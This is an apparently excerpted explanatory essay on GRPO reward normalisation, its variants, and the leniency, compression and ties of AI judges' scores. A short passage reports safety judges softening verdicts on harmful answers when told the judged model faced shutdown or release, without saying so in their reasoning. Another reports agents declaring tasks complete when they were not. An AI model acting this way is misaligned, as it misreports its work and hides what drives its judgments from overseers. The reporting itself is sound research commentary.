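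If all the scores in a group are equal, GRPO favours none of the answers, whereas a company's forced curve would still rank some employees above others. The formula alone would give zero divided by zero, so programs add a tiny constant to the denominator. Every advantage is then zero, and the group produces no update.

### How the division reweights prompts

With pass/fail scores, the effect of the division depends only on how many answers pass. Suppose k of G answers pass. The mean is k/G and the standard deviation is

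s = √( k(G − k) ) / G

When k of the G answers in a group pass, each pass has an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each fail has −√(k/(G − k)). In a group of eight, a single pass has an advantage of 2.65. If seven answers pass, each has an advantage of only 0.38, and the one fail has −2.65.

The rare outcome gets a large advantage, but only one answer in the group receives it. To find the influence of the whole prompt, add up the advantages of the passes and divide by G. The result is s. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove the general statement for any model:

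update = s × (average gradient of the passes − average gradient of the fails)

Without the division, the same sum gives s² in place of s.

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail | Weight with division (s) | Weight without (s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
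| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

A group split evenly between passes and failures has the greatest weight in both columns. A group with one pass has 66% of that weight when scores are divided by the spread and 44% when they aren't, so the division shifts influence towards lopsided groups.

The division changes what training maximises. Let p be the policy's pass rate on a prompt. Without the division, the average update follows the gradient of p, so training maximises the average pass rate. With the division and a large group, the average update follows that gradient divided by √(p(1−p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, as Thrampoulidis and colleagues had already shown. The multiplier 1/√(p(1−p)) is 2 for a prompt with a pass rate of 50%, 3.3 at 10% or 90%, and 4.6 at 5% or 95%. Raising a pass rate from 5% to 6% therefore counts about 2.2 times as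 much as raising one from 50% to 51%. Very easy prompts get as much extra weight as very hard ones, whereas the pass@k scaling of Matrenok and colleagues concentrates the weight on hard prompts.

A 2025 variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") drops the division to remove this effect, which its developers called a question-level difficulty bias. It also drops a separate adjustment for answer length.

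Bay and Yearick estimated the size of the tilt on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with records of how often Llama 3.1 8B solved each in 64 attempts. With very large groups, problems with a pass rate below 10% or above 90% would account for 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%. The tilt is much weaker at the group sizes developers often use, because the answers in a small group often all get the same score when the prompt is very hard or very easy.

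### Groups without a signal

A group of G independent answers is unanimous with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

The chance that all eight answers in a group get the same score, and so produce no update, is under 1% at a pass rate of 50% but 66% at a pass rate of 5%. Bay and Yearick calculate that 59% of groups of four, 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64 would produce no update across the Big-Math problems. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave a similar figure, 43%. The model solved 11.2% of the problems either every time or never, and larger groups would rarely help with those. These figures describe one fixed model. During training, the share of groups that produce no update changes as the policy improves, and it can rise because more problems become easy.

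DAPO, another variant from 2025, discards unanimous groups and samples more until the batch is full of mixed ones. Replacing a unanimous group with a group from a different prompt makes the batch more informative but leaves the average balance between prompts unchanged, because the unanimous group would have contributed nothing. Resampling the same prompt until its answers differ gives more weight to prompts that rarely produce mixed groups. With groups of eight, a prompt with a 5% pass rate produces a mixed group only about a third of the time, so resampling roughly triples its weight.

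Bay and Yearick compared the three methods in a simulation of 6,000 prompts, with starting pass rates taken from Big-Math and groups of eight. After 150 steps, the average pass rate on the quarter of prompts that started out hardest was 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. DAPO was fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so progress on one could not help another, though it might in a language model. Dividing by s, which is never above 0.5, at least doubles every step. Unless the learning rates made up for this, part of GRPO's lead over Dr. GRPO comes from larger steps.

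Selecting mixed groups also affects the baseline. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, consider only groups that contain both passes and fails. If a prompt has a pass rate of 5%, a mixed group of eight has at least one pass, so its mean is at least 12.5%, more than twice the true rate. A correct answer scores 0.95 above the true rate but, on average, only 0.83 above the group's mean, without dividing by the spread. At a pass rate of 95%, a wrong answer similarly gets −0.83 on average instead of −0.95. Yang and colleagues conclude that training gives correct answers to hard prompts too little credit and penalises errors on easy prompts too lightly. Dividing by the spread doesn't remove the bias, because the spread comes from the same selected groups. They propose reweighting prompts according to the model's past results, and report gains on five mathematics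 benchmarks.

The title of their paper suggests a larger flaw than the theory supports. As the paper acknowledges, the average error disappears once the unanimous groups are included. Much of the remaining shortfall also has a harmless cause. Bay and Yearick show that counting an answer in its own baseline multiplies every unscaled advantage by (G−1)/G, compared with averaging only the other answers. For a group of eight, this would reduce 0.95 to 7/8 of its value, or 0.83. In this example, nearly all of the missing credit comes from a constant factor that a slightly higher learning rate would offset.

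### Adding rewards before scaling them

Developers often want several things from an answer, such as a correct result in the right format. They usually add up the rewards and apply GRPO to the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that this can give an answer no more credit for meeting two requirements than for meeting one. Suppose there are two groups of two answers, scored on two pass/fail rewards. In the first group, one answer fails both and the other passes one, for totals of 0 and 1. In the second, one answer fails both and the other passes both, for totals of 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 in each group.

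GDPO, the proposed alternative, normalises each reward separately across the group and then adds the results. In the first group, the answers agree on one reward, which contributes nothing, and the other reward contributes −1 and +1. In the second, both rewards contribute, giving −2 and +2. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. This rescaling preserves the two-to-one ratio between the groups.

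Scaling the rewards separately also changes how they trade off. Suppose one of four answers is correct but badly formatted, two are well formatted but wrong, and the fourth is neither correct nor well formatted. The first three answers each have a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives each of them 0.58. GDPO gives the correct answer 0.73 and the two well-formatted ones 0.42 before the batch step, because it scores a success higher when fewer answers in the group achieve it.

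GDPO still loses some distinctions between answers. If two of three answers pass only the first test and the third passes only the second, all the totals are 1 and GRPO gives no update. With equal weights, GDPO gives none either, because its normalised scores for the two tests are exact opposites and cancel. Liu and colleagues, however, cite this case as one in which GDPO preserves a signal.

The first test of the method was on tool calling, in which a model must request the right external functions in a required format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. The table shows averages over five runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

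| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The third row is strong evidence for scaling. Without the division, accuracy held up but the model never learned the format, probably because two answers could differ by up to 6 points on correctness but only 1 on format. When the answers in a group differ only in format, dividing by the spread turns that small gap into a full-sized update.

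On mathematics problems, with one reward for correctness and another for staying under 4,000 tokens, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 combinations of three models and five test sets. It was more accurate in ten, equally accurate in one and less accurate in four. The largest accuracy gain over GRPO was on AIME, a difficult American competition, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. The model had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO shortened its answers with almost no loss of accuracy, while GRPO lowered its accuracy by 6.7 points.

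Neither method controlled the balance between rewards well. Both models quickly maximised the easy length reward, which reduced correctness, and halving its weight barely changed the number of overlong answers. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this change raised a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Han and colleagues suggested the same kind of condition for users' hearts.

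### One vote out of forty

A score can also be a share of votes. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to recommend films, books and music in response to Reddit requests. Several people usually reply to a request and name different titles, so a natural score for a title the model recommends is the share of those people who named it.

Suppose 40 people replied and the policy writes eight lists, which the method compares position by position. At one position, one list has a title that one person named, and the other seven have titles that nobody named. The named title scores 0.025 and gets an advantage of 2.65, while the others score 0. If all 40 people had named it, it would score 1, but its advantage would still be 2.65. The number of people who named it would affect its advantage only if another list also had a title at that position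 that someone named, with a different count.

The standard deviation of pass/fail scores can't vary this much. In groups of eight with both passes and fails, it lies between 0.33 and 0.50, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of two groups by a factor of at most 1.51. Li and colleagues show that the factor can reach 40 when the score is the share of 40 people who named a title. They chose a pass/fail score that gives 1 to any title that at least one person named. This score never distinguishes a title with one vote from a title with 40, whereas the share, after the division, still distinguishes them within a group but not between groups.

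In practice, the distortion did less damage than the worst case suggests. One run that combined vote shares with per-group scaling diverged after about 850 steps, when the Llama model's KL divergence from its starting point rose from 0.6 to 47. But when Li and colleagues added controls on list length and trained Qwen3.5-2B, the vote-share and pass/fail scores did equally well. On average, the lists contained 22.5% of the titles a person had named.

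The same experiment compared dividing by the spread within each group with dividing by the spread over the whole batch. With the batch's spread, the result fell to 21.8% for pass/fail scores and 22.0% for vote shares, so per-group scaling helped both. In larger models, the choice of divisor made no clear difference for pass/fail scores.

### Overconfident forecasts

The division does more harm when the outcome depends partly on chance. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of an event and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability they had given the actual outcome. This proper scoring rule favours honest forecasts, as does the confidence reward of Damani and colleagues.

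Dividing by the spread can break this property, as a group of two shows. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the two answers forecast 70% and 99%. If the event happens, the bolder forecast scores 0.35 higher. If it doesn't, the bolder forecast scores 3.40 lower. Without the division, each advantage is half the gap, so the average advantage of the 99% forecast is

0.7 × 0.17 − 0.3 × 1.70 = −0.39

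Training moves away from it, as it should. With the division, the better forecast always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however large the gap, so the average advantage of the 99% forecast becomes

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = +0.4

The rare loss is about ten times as large as the common gain, but the division removes that difference. In larger groups the effect is less drastic but has the same direction. When most forecasts are above 50%, their scores spread out more if the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the penalties that should restrain overconfidence. This imbalance grows as the policy's forecasts become more extreme.

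Bereket and Leskovec first trained a minimal model on simulated questions from 20 categories, each with its own true probability. GRPO drove the forecasts to the limits of the allowed range, 1% for categories with a true probability below one half and 99% for the rest. They then trained Qwen3-4B to forecast whether reducing the activity of one gene in real laboratory experiments would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in a cell. The table also includes RLOO, which uses the average of the other answers as its baseline and doesn't divide by the spread.

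| Method | Calibration error, simulated | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Removing the division fixed nearly all of the miscalibration. Accuracy barely differed between the methods, because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. A developer tracking only accuracy would have missed the problem. The experiments used a logarithmic reward, but a calculation with the Brier score showed a similar bias in the advantages.

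### Forced ranking of employees

Like the lenient judge, many managers who can rate people freely give nearly everyone a high rating, so the ratings stop distinguishing between employees. Forced ranking prevents this inflation by fixing in advance how many people may receive each grade. General Electric popularised it in the 1980s. A typical rule puts 15% of a team at the top, 70% in the middle and 15% at the bottom, and ties promotion and dismissal to these grades. Economists have also defended such contests, arguing that it is often easier to see who did better than to measure how much each person produced. Microsoft abandoned the system in 2013 after complaints that employees competed instead of cooperating.

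*Tournament-Based Performance Evaluation and Systematic Misallocation* (McEntire, 2025) simulated a company of 994 engineers in 142 teams of seven. Each manager knew exactly how talented every team member was, dismissed the weakest and promoted the strongest. A dismissal counted as wrong if the person was not among the weakest 15% of the whole company. With randomly assembled teams, 45 of the 142 dismissals (32%) were wrong. That rose to 76 (53%) when about half of the variation in talent lay between teams. Promotions had the same error rates.

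McEntire describes the outcomes as indistinguishable from random allocation, but the simulation doesn't support that, because choosing people at random would be wrong about 85% of the time. The 53% figure also depends on an assumption about how unequal teams are, not on company data. The direction of the effect is still convincing. A team of seven is too small to represent the whole workforce, so the weakest member of a strong team may be better than the strongest member of a weak one.

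GRPO also scores each answer only against its own group, so it discourages three answers that scored 9 if a fourth scored 9.1, and rewards the best of a poor group as strongly as the best of a good one. But every error in McEntire's simulation came from comparing people across teams, and GRPO doesn't need to compare answers across prompts. The policy has to answer each prompt it receives, so it only needs to learn which answers to that prompt are better. Small groups distort how much each prompt counts and make single updates noisy, but they don't make the policy replace a good answer to one question with a bad answer to another. Training also draws new groups continually, so an unlucky comparison can average out, unlike a dismissal. Employees whose jobs depend on a ranking may also hoard information or avoid strong teammates, which isn't possible for sampled answers.

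Some developers compare answers against a wider standard than their own group. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, replace the group's mean and spread with the running mean and spread of past rewards for users with similar tastes. Four equally good answers can then all receive a positive advantage. Adding the same amount to every answer's advantage has no effect on average, so the lasting change comes from dividing by a spread that no longer depends on how much one small group happened to vary. A model trained this way correctly chose the next film a user would watch from four candidates 65.8% of the time, compared with 63.8% for GRPO.

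GRPO also corrects inflated scores less well than forced ranking does. Under forced ranking, a company can make a manager who rates everyone "excellent" look again and find differences. GRPO only rescales the scores it receives, so it can't distinguish between answers that a judge has given the same top score.

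## AI judges that score answers out of five, ten or a hundred

When no program can check an answer, as with advice, stories or explanations, developers often ask an AI judge to score it out of 5 or 10. The judge reads the prompt and one answer, usually with no reference answer to compare it with. GRPO can only learn from a group of answers if they receive different scores.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, tested how well such marks separate answers. They took 5,000 prompts from the Tülu preference data, an open collection that pairs each prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Twelve judges, including three models that their developers had trained specifically for judging, rated both answers on scales from 1 to 5 and from 1 to 10. Each judge rated every answer ten times, with some randomness in its output.

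### Crowded marks and frequent ties

On the ten-point scale, chosen answers nearly always got high marks, often above 8, and rejected answers got only slightly lower ones. Some judges gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. The marks also changed from one run to the next. The most consistent judges gave an answer their most frequent mark for it in 70–80% of ratings, and the least consistent did so in only 40–50%. When most marks fall on two or three values, a one-point change is often enough to reverse the order of two answers.

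The table shows how often the chosen answer got a higher, equal or lower mark than the rejected one. The last row gives the average across all 12 judges.

| Judge | 1–5: higher / equal / lower | 1–10: higher / equal / lower |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 50.1 / 42.5 / 7.4% | 61.2 / 27.1 / 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 35.7 / 51.8 / 12.5% | 38.9 / 44.2 / 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9 / 69.0 / 14.1% | 34.3 / 33.8 / 31.9% |
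| Average of 12 | 33.8 / 53.2 / 13.0% | 43.2 / 35.6 / 21.2% |

On the five-point scale, the average judge gave both answers the same score in more than half of the pairs. A tie provides no information about which answer the policy should favour, and GRPO magnifies the random variation between runs when it divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores.

GPT-4 supplied the preferences in this data, so the table measures agreement with another model rather than with people. High marks also don't prove that a judge is generous, because capable models wrote many of the rejected answers and some of those may deserve a 7. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most answers look strong when a judge sees them one at a time. To find out whether the marks are too high, someone has to compare them with marks from people.

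### Leniency, compression and avoided extremes

A straight line can describe much of the difference between a judge's marks and the marks that answers deserve:

judge's mark = a + b × deserved mark + error

A judge that is lenient but otherwise accurate has a slope b of 1 and an offset a above zero, so every mark is too high by the same amount. A compressing judge has a slope below 1, so its marks understate real differences between answers. Central tendency, a term from research on human raters, means avoiding the ends of the scale. It shrinks the differences among very good answers and among very bad ones, but may preserve those in the middle. The examples in the table are invented, and the marks for the compressing judge are averages.

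| Deserved mark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient by one point | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compressing (a = 3.5, b = 0.3) | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Avoiding the extremes | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

If two answers deserve 4 and 5 and start equally likely, training on accurate marks with β = 1 gives the better one a probability of 73%. That falls to 57% under the compressing judge and 50% under the other two, which give both answers the same mark. If the answers deserve 2 and 3, only the compressing judge leaves the better one below 73%. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would restore the compressed gaps but not separate the ties.

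*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) fits a similar line to correct a judge's marks, but it predicts the human mark from the judge's mark, which reverses the equation above. The paper describes a slope far below 1 as compression, but that reading suits the equation above. In the reversed equation, the slope must be above 1 to stretch the marks of an accurate but compressing judge back out.

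### Which judges are lenient

Recent comparisons with people suggest that not all AI judges are lenient. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared the scores that human experts and five AI judges gave the same 302 answers. Four judges scored higher than the experts on average, while GPT-5.4 scored about one percentage point lower. A small average difference can hide large errors on individual answers. Grok 4.3 was only 2 points too generous overall, but its marks for individual answers were off by 13 points on average, the worst of the five.

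Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found the opposite tendency when they compared three language models with human raters on seven datasets, including essays, chatbot replies and dialogues. On six of the seven, every model gave lower marks than the human raters. The raters had followed each dataset's own instructions, which the models never saw, so unwritten conventions about what counts as a good mark may explain part of the difference.

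Judges can also differ widely on the same task. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving examination, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The average marks of the harshest and most generous models were 219 points apart, yet every model's marks had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human marks. Correlation ignores a constant offset, so a developer who checked only the correlation would have thought the models nearly interchangeable. Replacing a model with a newer version changed the marks by up to 133 points.

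A constant offset in a judge's scores cancels in training unless two judges split the answers within a group. An answer could then gain 100 points or more because of which judge scored it. Offsets also matter when developers keep only the answers that score above a fixed threshold.

Leniency does more damage in pass/fail judging, where a lenient judge gives a failure the same score as a success. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models as judges of computer-use agents, which carry out tasks by operating websites and applications. Human annotators had labelled 1,019 recorded attempts, 57% of them as failures. The models tended to accept attempts in which the agent declared the task complete but had not completed it. On 284 difficult attempts, the average judge was right 52% of the time and the best under 70%.

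### Telling a judge what its verdict will cause

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) showed in *Context Over Content* that one sentence in a judge's instructions can affect its leniency. They asked three models to judge whether each of the same 1,520 answers was safe. In some runs, they added a sentence telling the judge that the model that wrote the answers would be retrained or permanently shut down if its scores were low. In others, the added sentence told the judge that the model would be released to millions of users if its scores were high.

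The largest effect appeared in a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It judged subtly harmful answers to one set of prompts "unsafe" 33.1% of the time without the extra sentence and 23.3% of the time when the sentence mentioned release. A threat of shutdown lowered the rate by only 2.3 points, so the effect did not grow with the severity of the consequence. A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in the model's 4,560 written explanations.

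The 9.8-point drop is the most extreme of 72 results, and DeepSeek-R1's output was partly random. The general direction is better supported, since 58 of the 72 showed more leniency or no change. But Gupta and colleagues count "no change" toward leniency, which makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is.

The softening was also uneven. The same model initially judged 9.4% of good answers "unsafe", and that rate fell by only 1.3 points when the sentence mentioned release. The gap between its rates of "unsafe" verdicts on harmful and good answers therefore narrowed from 23.7 points to 15.2, which weakens the training signal against harmful answers. Developers can avoid this cause of the narrowing by leaving the consequences out of the judge's instructions.

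### Avoided extremes and stretched gaps

AI models showed both compression and central tendency when they scored clock drawings. Doctors ask patients to draw a clock face as a test for dementia and score the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, gave 597 drawings, about 100 for each score, to models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families. The models gave too few 0s and 5s and too many 1s and 4s. A judge that turned every 0 into a 1 and every 5 into a 4 would shrink the gap between the worst and best drawings from five points to three.

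GPT-5 came within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, so a developer who looked only at that figure could have missed the fault. Zhang and colleagues then showed GPT-5 thirty scored drawings, five for each score, before it marked a new one. They also tried a prompt without medical terms. Neither change removed the fault.

Any imperfect rater would show some of this pattern. A 5 can only be misjudged downwards and a 0 only upwards, so random mistakes alone push marks at the ends towards the middle. But image models trained on thousands of scored drawings produced a spread of scores close to the true one, even though the best of them also made mistakes, so random error probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

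AI judges can also exaggerate gaps between answers. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a model and a person scored code that software had reconstructed from a finished program, before and after another model tidied it. Both usually preferred the tidied version, but the average gap between versions was 2.8 times as large in the model's scores as in the person's. With only one person and 20 pairs, the comparison can't show whose scores were wrong.

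### Correcting the marks afterwards

A small set of answers with human marks can reveal a judge's offset and slope. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 essays were enough to remove most of the error that calibration could remove. Correction almost eliminated an apparent decline of 133 points caused by a change of model version, but the disagreements about individual essays remained.

Quantile matching can correct an AI judge's marks even when the gap between them and human marks varies along the scale. It replaces each of the judge's marks with the human mark at the same percentile. If 80% of the judge's marks are 8 or lower and 80% of human marks are 6 or lower, an 8 becomes a 6. Examination boards use this method to compare different tests, and *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) adapts it so that it can update as new marks arrive.

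These corrections help training less than they help reporting. Fitting one straight line to the marks for all prompts has the same effect on the ideal policy as changing β. Quantile matching can change the relative sizes of the gaps between marks, but neither method can separate answers that received the same mark.

### Why a longer scale may not help

Giving the judge more marks to choose from can reduce ties, but in the Tülu experiment it barely improved accuracy. Moving from a five-point scale to a ten-point one cut the average share of ties from 53.2% to 35.6%. The share of pairs ranked correctly rose by 9.4 percentage points, and the share ranked incorrectly rose by 8.2. If a tie counts as half a correct answer, because a coin toss would be right half the time, average accuracy rose from 60.4% to 61.0%, and it fell for five of the twelve judges.

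The benefit of a finer scale depended on how well the judge could tell answers apart. Of the ties that Llama 70B broke, net of other changes, it put 72% in the right order, while InternLM2.5 20B did no better than chance. If a judge's estimate of quality is typically off by half a point out of 5, a mark out of 100 will typically be off by 10 points, and the extra digits will carry no information about quality.

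Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the effect of a scale's range separately from how finely raters could score. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They could use fractions on every scale, so they could give 3.7 out of 5 as the equivalent of 74 out of 100. If raters had just converted their scores from one scale to another, the results would have been the same on all three.

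The models' average scores were closest to the students' on the scale from 0 to 5 and furthest from them on the scale from 0 to 10. The models scored consistently across scales when they judged how similar two sentences were or whether a text was toxic. They were much less consistent on open-ended chat answers and summaries, where developers most need an AI judge.

This is not a strong reason to choose 0–5 for training, because the measure of agreement penalises a constant offset, which training ignores, and the best scale differed between tasks. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 1–3, 1–5, 1–7, 1–10 and 1–100 in 30 combinations of model and dataset. Each scale gave the best rank correlation with human marks in at least one combination. Choosing the scale using a separate set of human-marked examples worked better than always using 1–5 or 1–10.

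### Turning the scale upside down

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, kept the description of each level but reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant the worst. A judge that follows the descriptions should give an excellent answer a 5 on the ordinary scale and a 1 on the reversed one. Subtracting the reversed score from 6 makes the two comparable.

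Judges don't always repeat their own marks, even with randomness switched off, so Kim and colleagues measured how much more often marks changed when the scale was reversed than when the judge simply repeated the task. They tested seven judges on five benchmarks, and in 30 of the 35 combinations agreement fell by more than two percentage points. Gemma-4-31B gave a set of summaries the same marks 97.7% of the time when it repeated the task, but only 80.8% when the scale was reversed. On a ten-point scale for chat answers, its agreement fell from 95.6% to 62.3%. GPT-5.4's agreement on the summaries fell only from 86.2% to 81.9%.

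Kim and colleagues propose scoring each answer on both the ordinary and the reversed scale, converting the reversed mark back, and averaging the two. Suppose an answer deserves 3 and the judge's preference for high numbers adds one point. The answer gets a 4 on both scales, but the reversed 4 converts to 2, so the average is 3. The bias cancels because it raises the ordinary mark and lowers the converted one. Kim and colleagues don't assume that the errors will always cancel exactly, but averaging made the scores depend less on the scale's direction without lowering agreement with people.

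Averaging in both directions doubles the amount of judging, and it is unnecessary in training if the judge's bias towards high numbers adds the same amount to every answer's score. It is useful where the bias affects some answers more than others, for instance when the judge defaults to a familiar number because its confidence is low.

### Averaging over the judge's probabilities

A language model doesn't settle on a mark until it writes the token. Just before that, it has a probability for each possible mark, and the written mark discards most of this information. A probability-weighted score keeps it:

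score = Σ n × P(n)

where P(n) is the probability of the mark n, rescaled so that the probabilities of all allowed marks add up to one. In this invented example, two answers have the same most likely mark.

| | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most likely mark | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10% | 60% | 30% | 4 | 4.2 |
| Answer B | 30% | 60% | 10% | 4 | 3.8 |

A judge that always writes its most likely mark gives both answers a 4. If the judge instead samples each mark from these probabilities, A gets the higher mark 45% of the time, B gets it 13% of the time, and they tie 42% of the time. The weighted score puts A ahead by 0.4 every time. Averaging many sampled ratings would approach the same value, but the weighted score needs only one call to the judge.

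Girrbach and colleagues tested this score on collections of answer pairs with known preferences. It matched or beat written marks on the ten-point scale for most judges, and raised average accuracy by up to five percentage points. They broke ties between written marks at random, so the written marks already got credit for half of their ties. In most of the valid runs in *JudgeMoE*, weighted scores also had higher rank correlations with human marks than the most likely mark did.

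The method can fail when a model's probabilities are unreliable. Prometheus, one of the models trained for judging, didn't follow the instruction to write only a number, so the score was useless. For such models, Girrbach and colleagues recovered a useful score by training a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity at the point where it would write the mark. A third option is to ask the judge whether an answer is good and use the probability that it answers "yes" as the score. This was effective for choosing between two answers, but most of these probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so they matched graded human marks less well.

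Weighted scores treat the steps between marks as equal, as any average of ratings does, and they don't correct a judge's leniency. They also pull scores slightly away from the ends of the scale, because an answer can score exactly 5 out of 5 only if the judge is certain. A judge that reasons before marking may be almost certain of its mark by the time it writes it, as Anthropic's model was with comparisons in Constitutional AI. Averaging over the possible marks within a single call then changes the score very little.

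### Pooling several judges

Averaging repeated scores from one judge reduces random variation but not systematic errors. Sunkavalli found that averaging made a model's essay marks more stable, but on most of the tests they were still less accurate than a second trained human's. Different judges might make different mistakes, which averaging across judges could cancel.

How much averaging several judges' scores reduces error depends on whether their mistakes are independent. If six judges make equally large, independent errors, averaging their scores cuts the error variance to one sixth (17%) of a single judge's. If each pair of judges has errors with a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 58%, and no number of judges can bring it below 50%.

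Rao and Callison-Burch found that AI judges make many of the same mistakes. One of their judges, Jev, is a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. In the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. On all seven sets with graded marks, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human raters. Agreement among AI judges may therefore reflect a shared bias.

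*JudgeMoE* takes a weighted geometric mean of the judges' probabilities for each mark, rescales the results to add up to one, and only then works out a score. Suppose one judge is split evenly between 4 and 5, while another puts 99.9% on 4 and 0.1% on 5. An ordinary average gives a 25% chance of a 5, while the geometric mean, with equal weights, gives 3%. This method favours marks that the judges agree on, but it lets one overconfident judge nearly rule out a mark. A small network therefore learns from human-marked examples how much weight to give each judge on each answer.

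The researchers pooled six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and measured rank correlation with human marks, where 1 is perfect. In the original ten tests, the correlation averaged 0.304 for the equally weighted pool, 0.341 for the best single judge in each test and 0.383 for the pool with learned weights. The equally weighted pool did worse than the best judge, although a developer wouldn't know in advance which judge that was. The learned pool's lead over the best judge was within the margin of error. With six more tests added, the lead averaged 0.039 across all 16, and the learned pool was ahead in 12 of them. This is a modest gain for a method that requires running six models and collecting human marks to train the weights.

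### Training on a model's own marks

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta used a single model as both policy and judge. They started from Llama 2 70B and had it write four answers to each prompt, then score each answer out of 5 three times. They averaged the three scores, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO, discarding any pair with equal scores. The improved model wrote and scored the answers for the next round.

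Scores crowded together here too. So many of the examples for teaching the model to judge had a score of 4 that the researchers removed some of them. The method still worked at first. GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9% of the time for the first version, 15.4% for the second and 20.4% for the third.

DPO uses only the order of the two answers, so leniency and compression don't affect the update unless they create ties or reverse the order. But the answers themselves can become too similar. The DPO update for a pair is proportional to

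β × (1 − σ(d)) × (gradient for the chosen answer − gradient for the rejected answer)

Here d measures how much training has already shifted the policy towards the chosen answer. If the answers are almost the same, the gradients almost cancel, and the model learns little from the pair.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that the score gap between Llama 3.1 8B's chosen and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of its original size over four rounds. GPT-4o-mini supplied these scores throughout, so the shrinkage was not due to changes in the model's own judging. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more similar. As the model improved, even its worst answer to a prompt was fairly good.

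Their remedy keeps the chosen and rejected answers apart. The rejected answer usually comes from the model as it was before any self-rewarding training. To find the chosen answer, they train a temporary, more advanced version of the model and use its best answer if that scores higher than the current model's. Each round requires training two models, so they compared two rounds of this method with four of the ordinary one.

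| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 5.96% | 8.73% |
| Self-rewarding, four rounds | 19.69% | 19.92% |
| Old rejected answers only, four rounds | 29.06% | 25.73% |
| Both changes, two rounds | 29.44% | 27.94% |

Most of the gain came from the old rejected answers. Longer answers explain only a small part of it, since the lead was still eight points after correcting for length. The gain varied between models. Qwen2.5-7B reached 35.9% with the new method, compared with 18.1% with the ordinary one, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 33.7%, compared with 32.9%.

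Wang and colleagues describe ordinary self-rewarding as heading for collapse, but its AlpacaEval win rate rose in all four rounds. The shrinking gap had slowed learning but not yet stopped it. Their remedy doesn't improve the judge. When they replaced the model's own marks with those of a separate 13-billion-parameter judge, both methods improved markedly. GPT-4o judged the final comparisons, so if it shares a preference with the training judge, learning that preference would count as progress.

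### Policies that learn to deceive the judge

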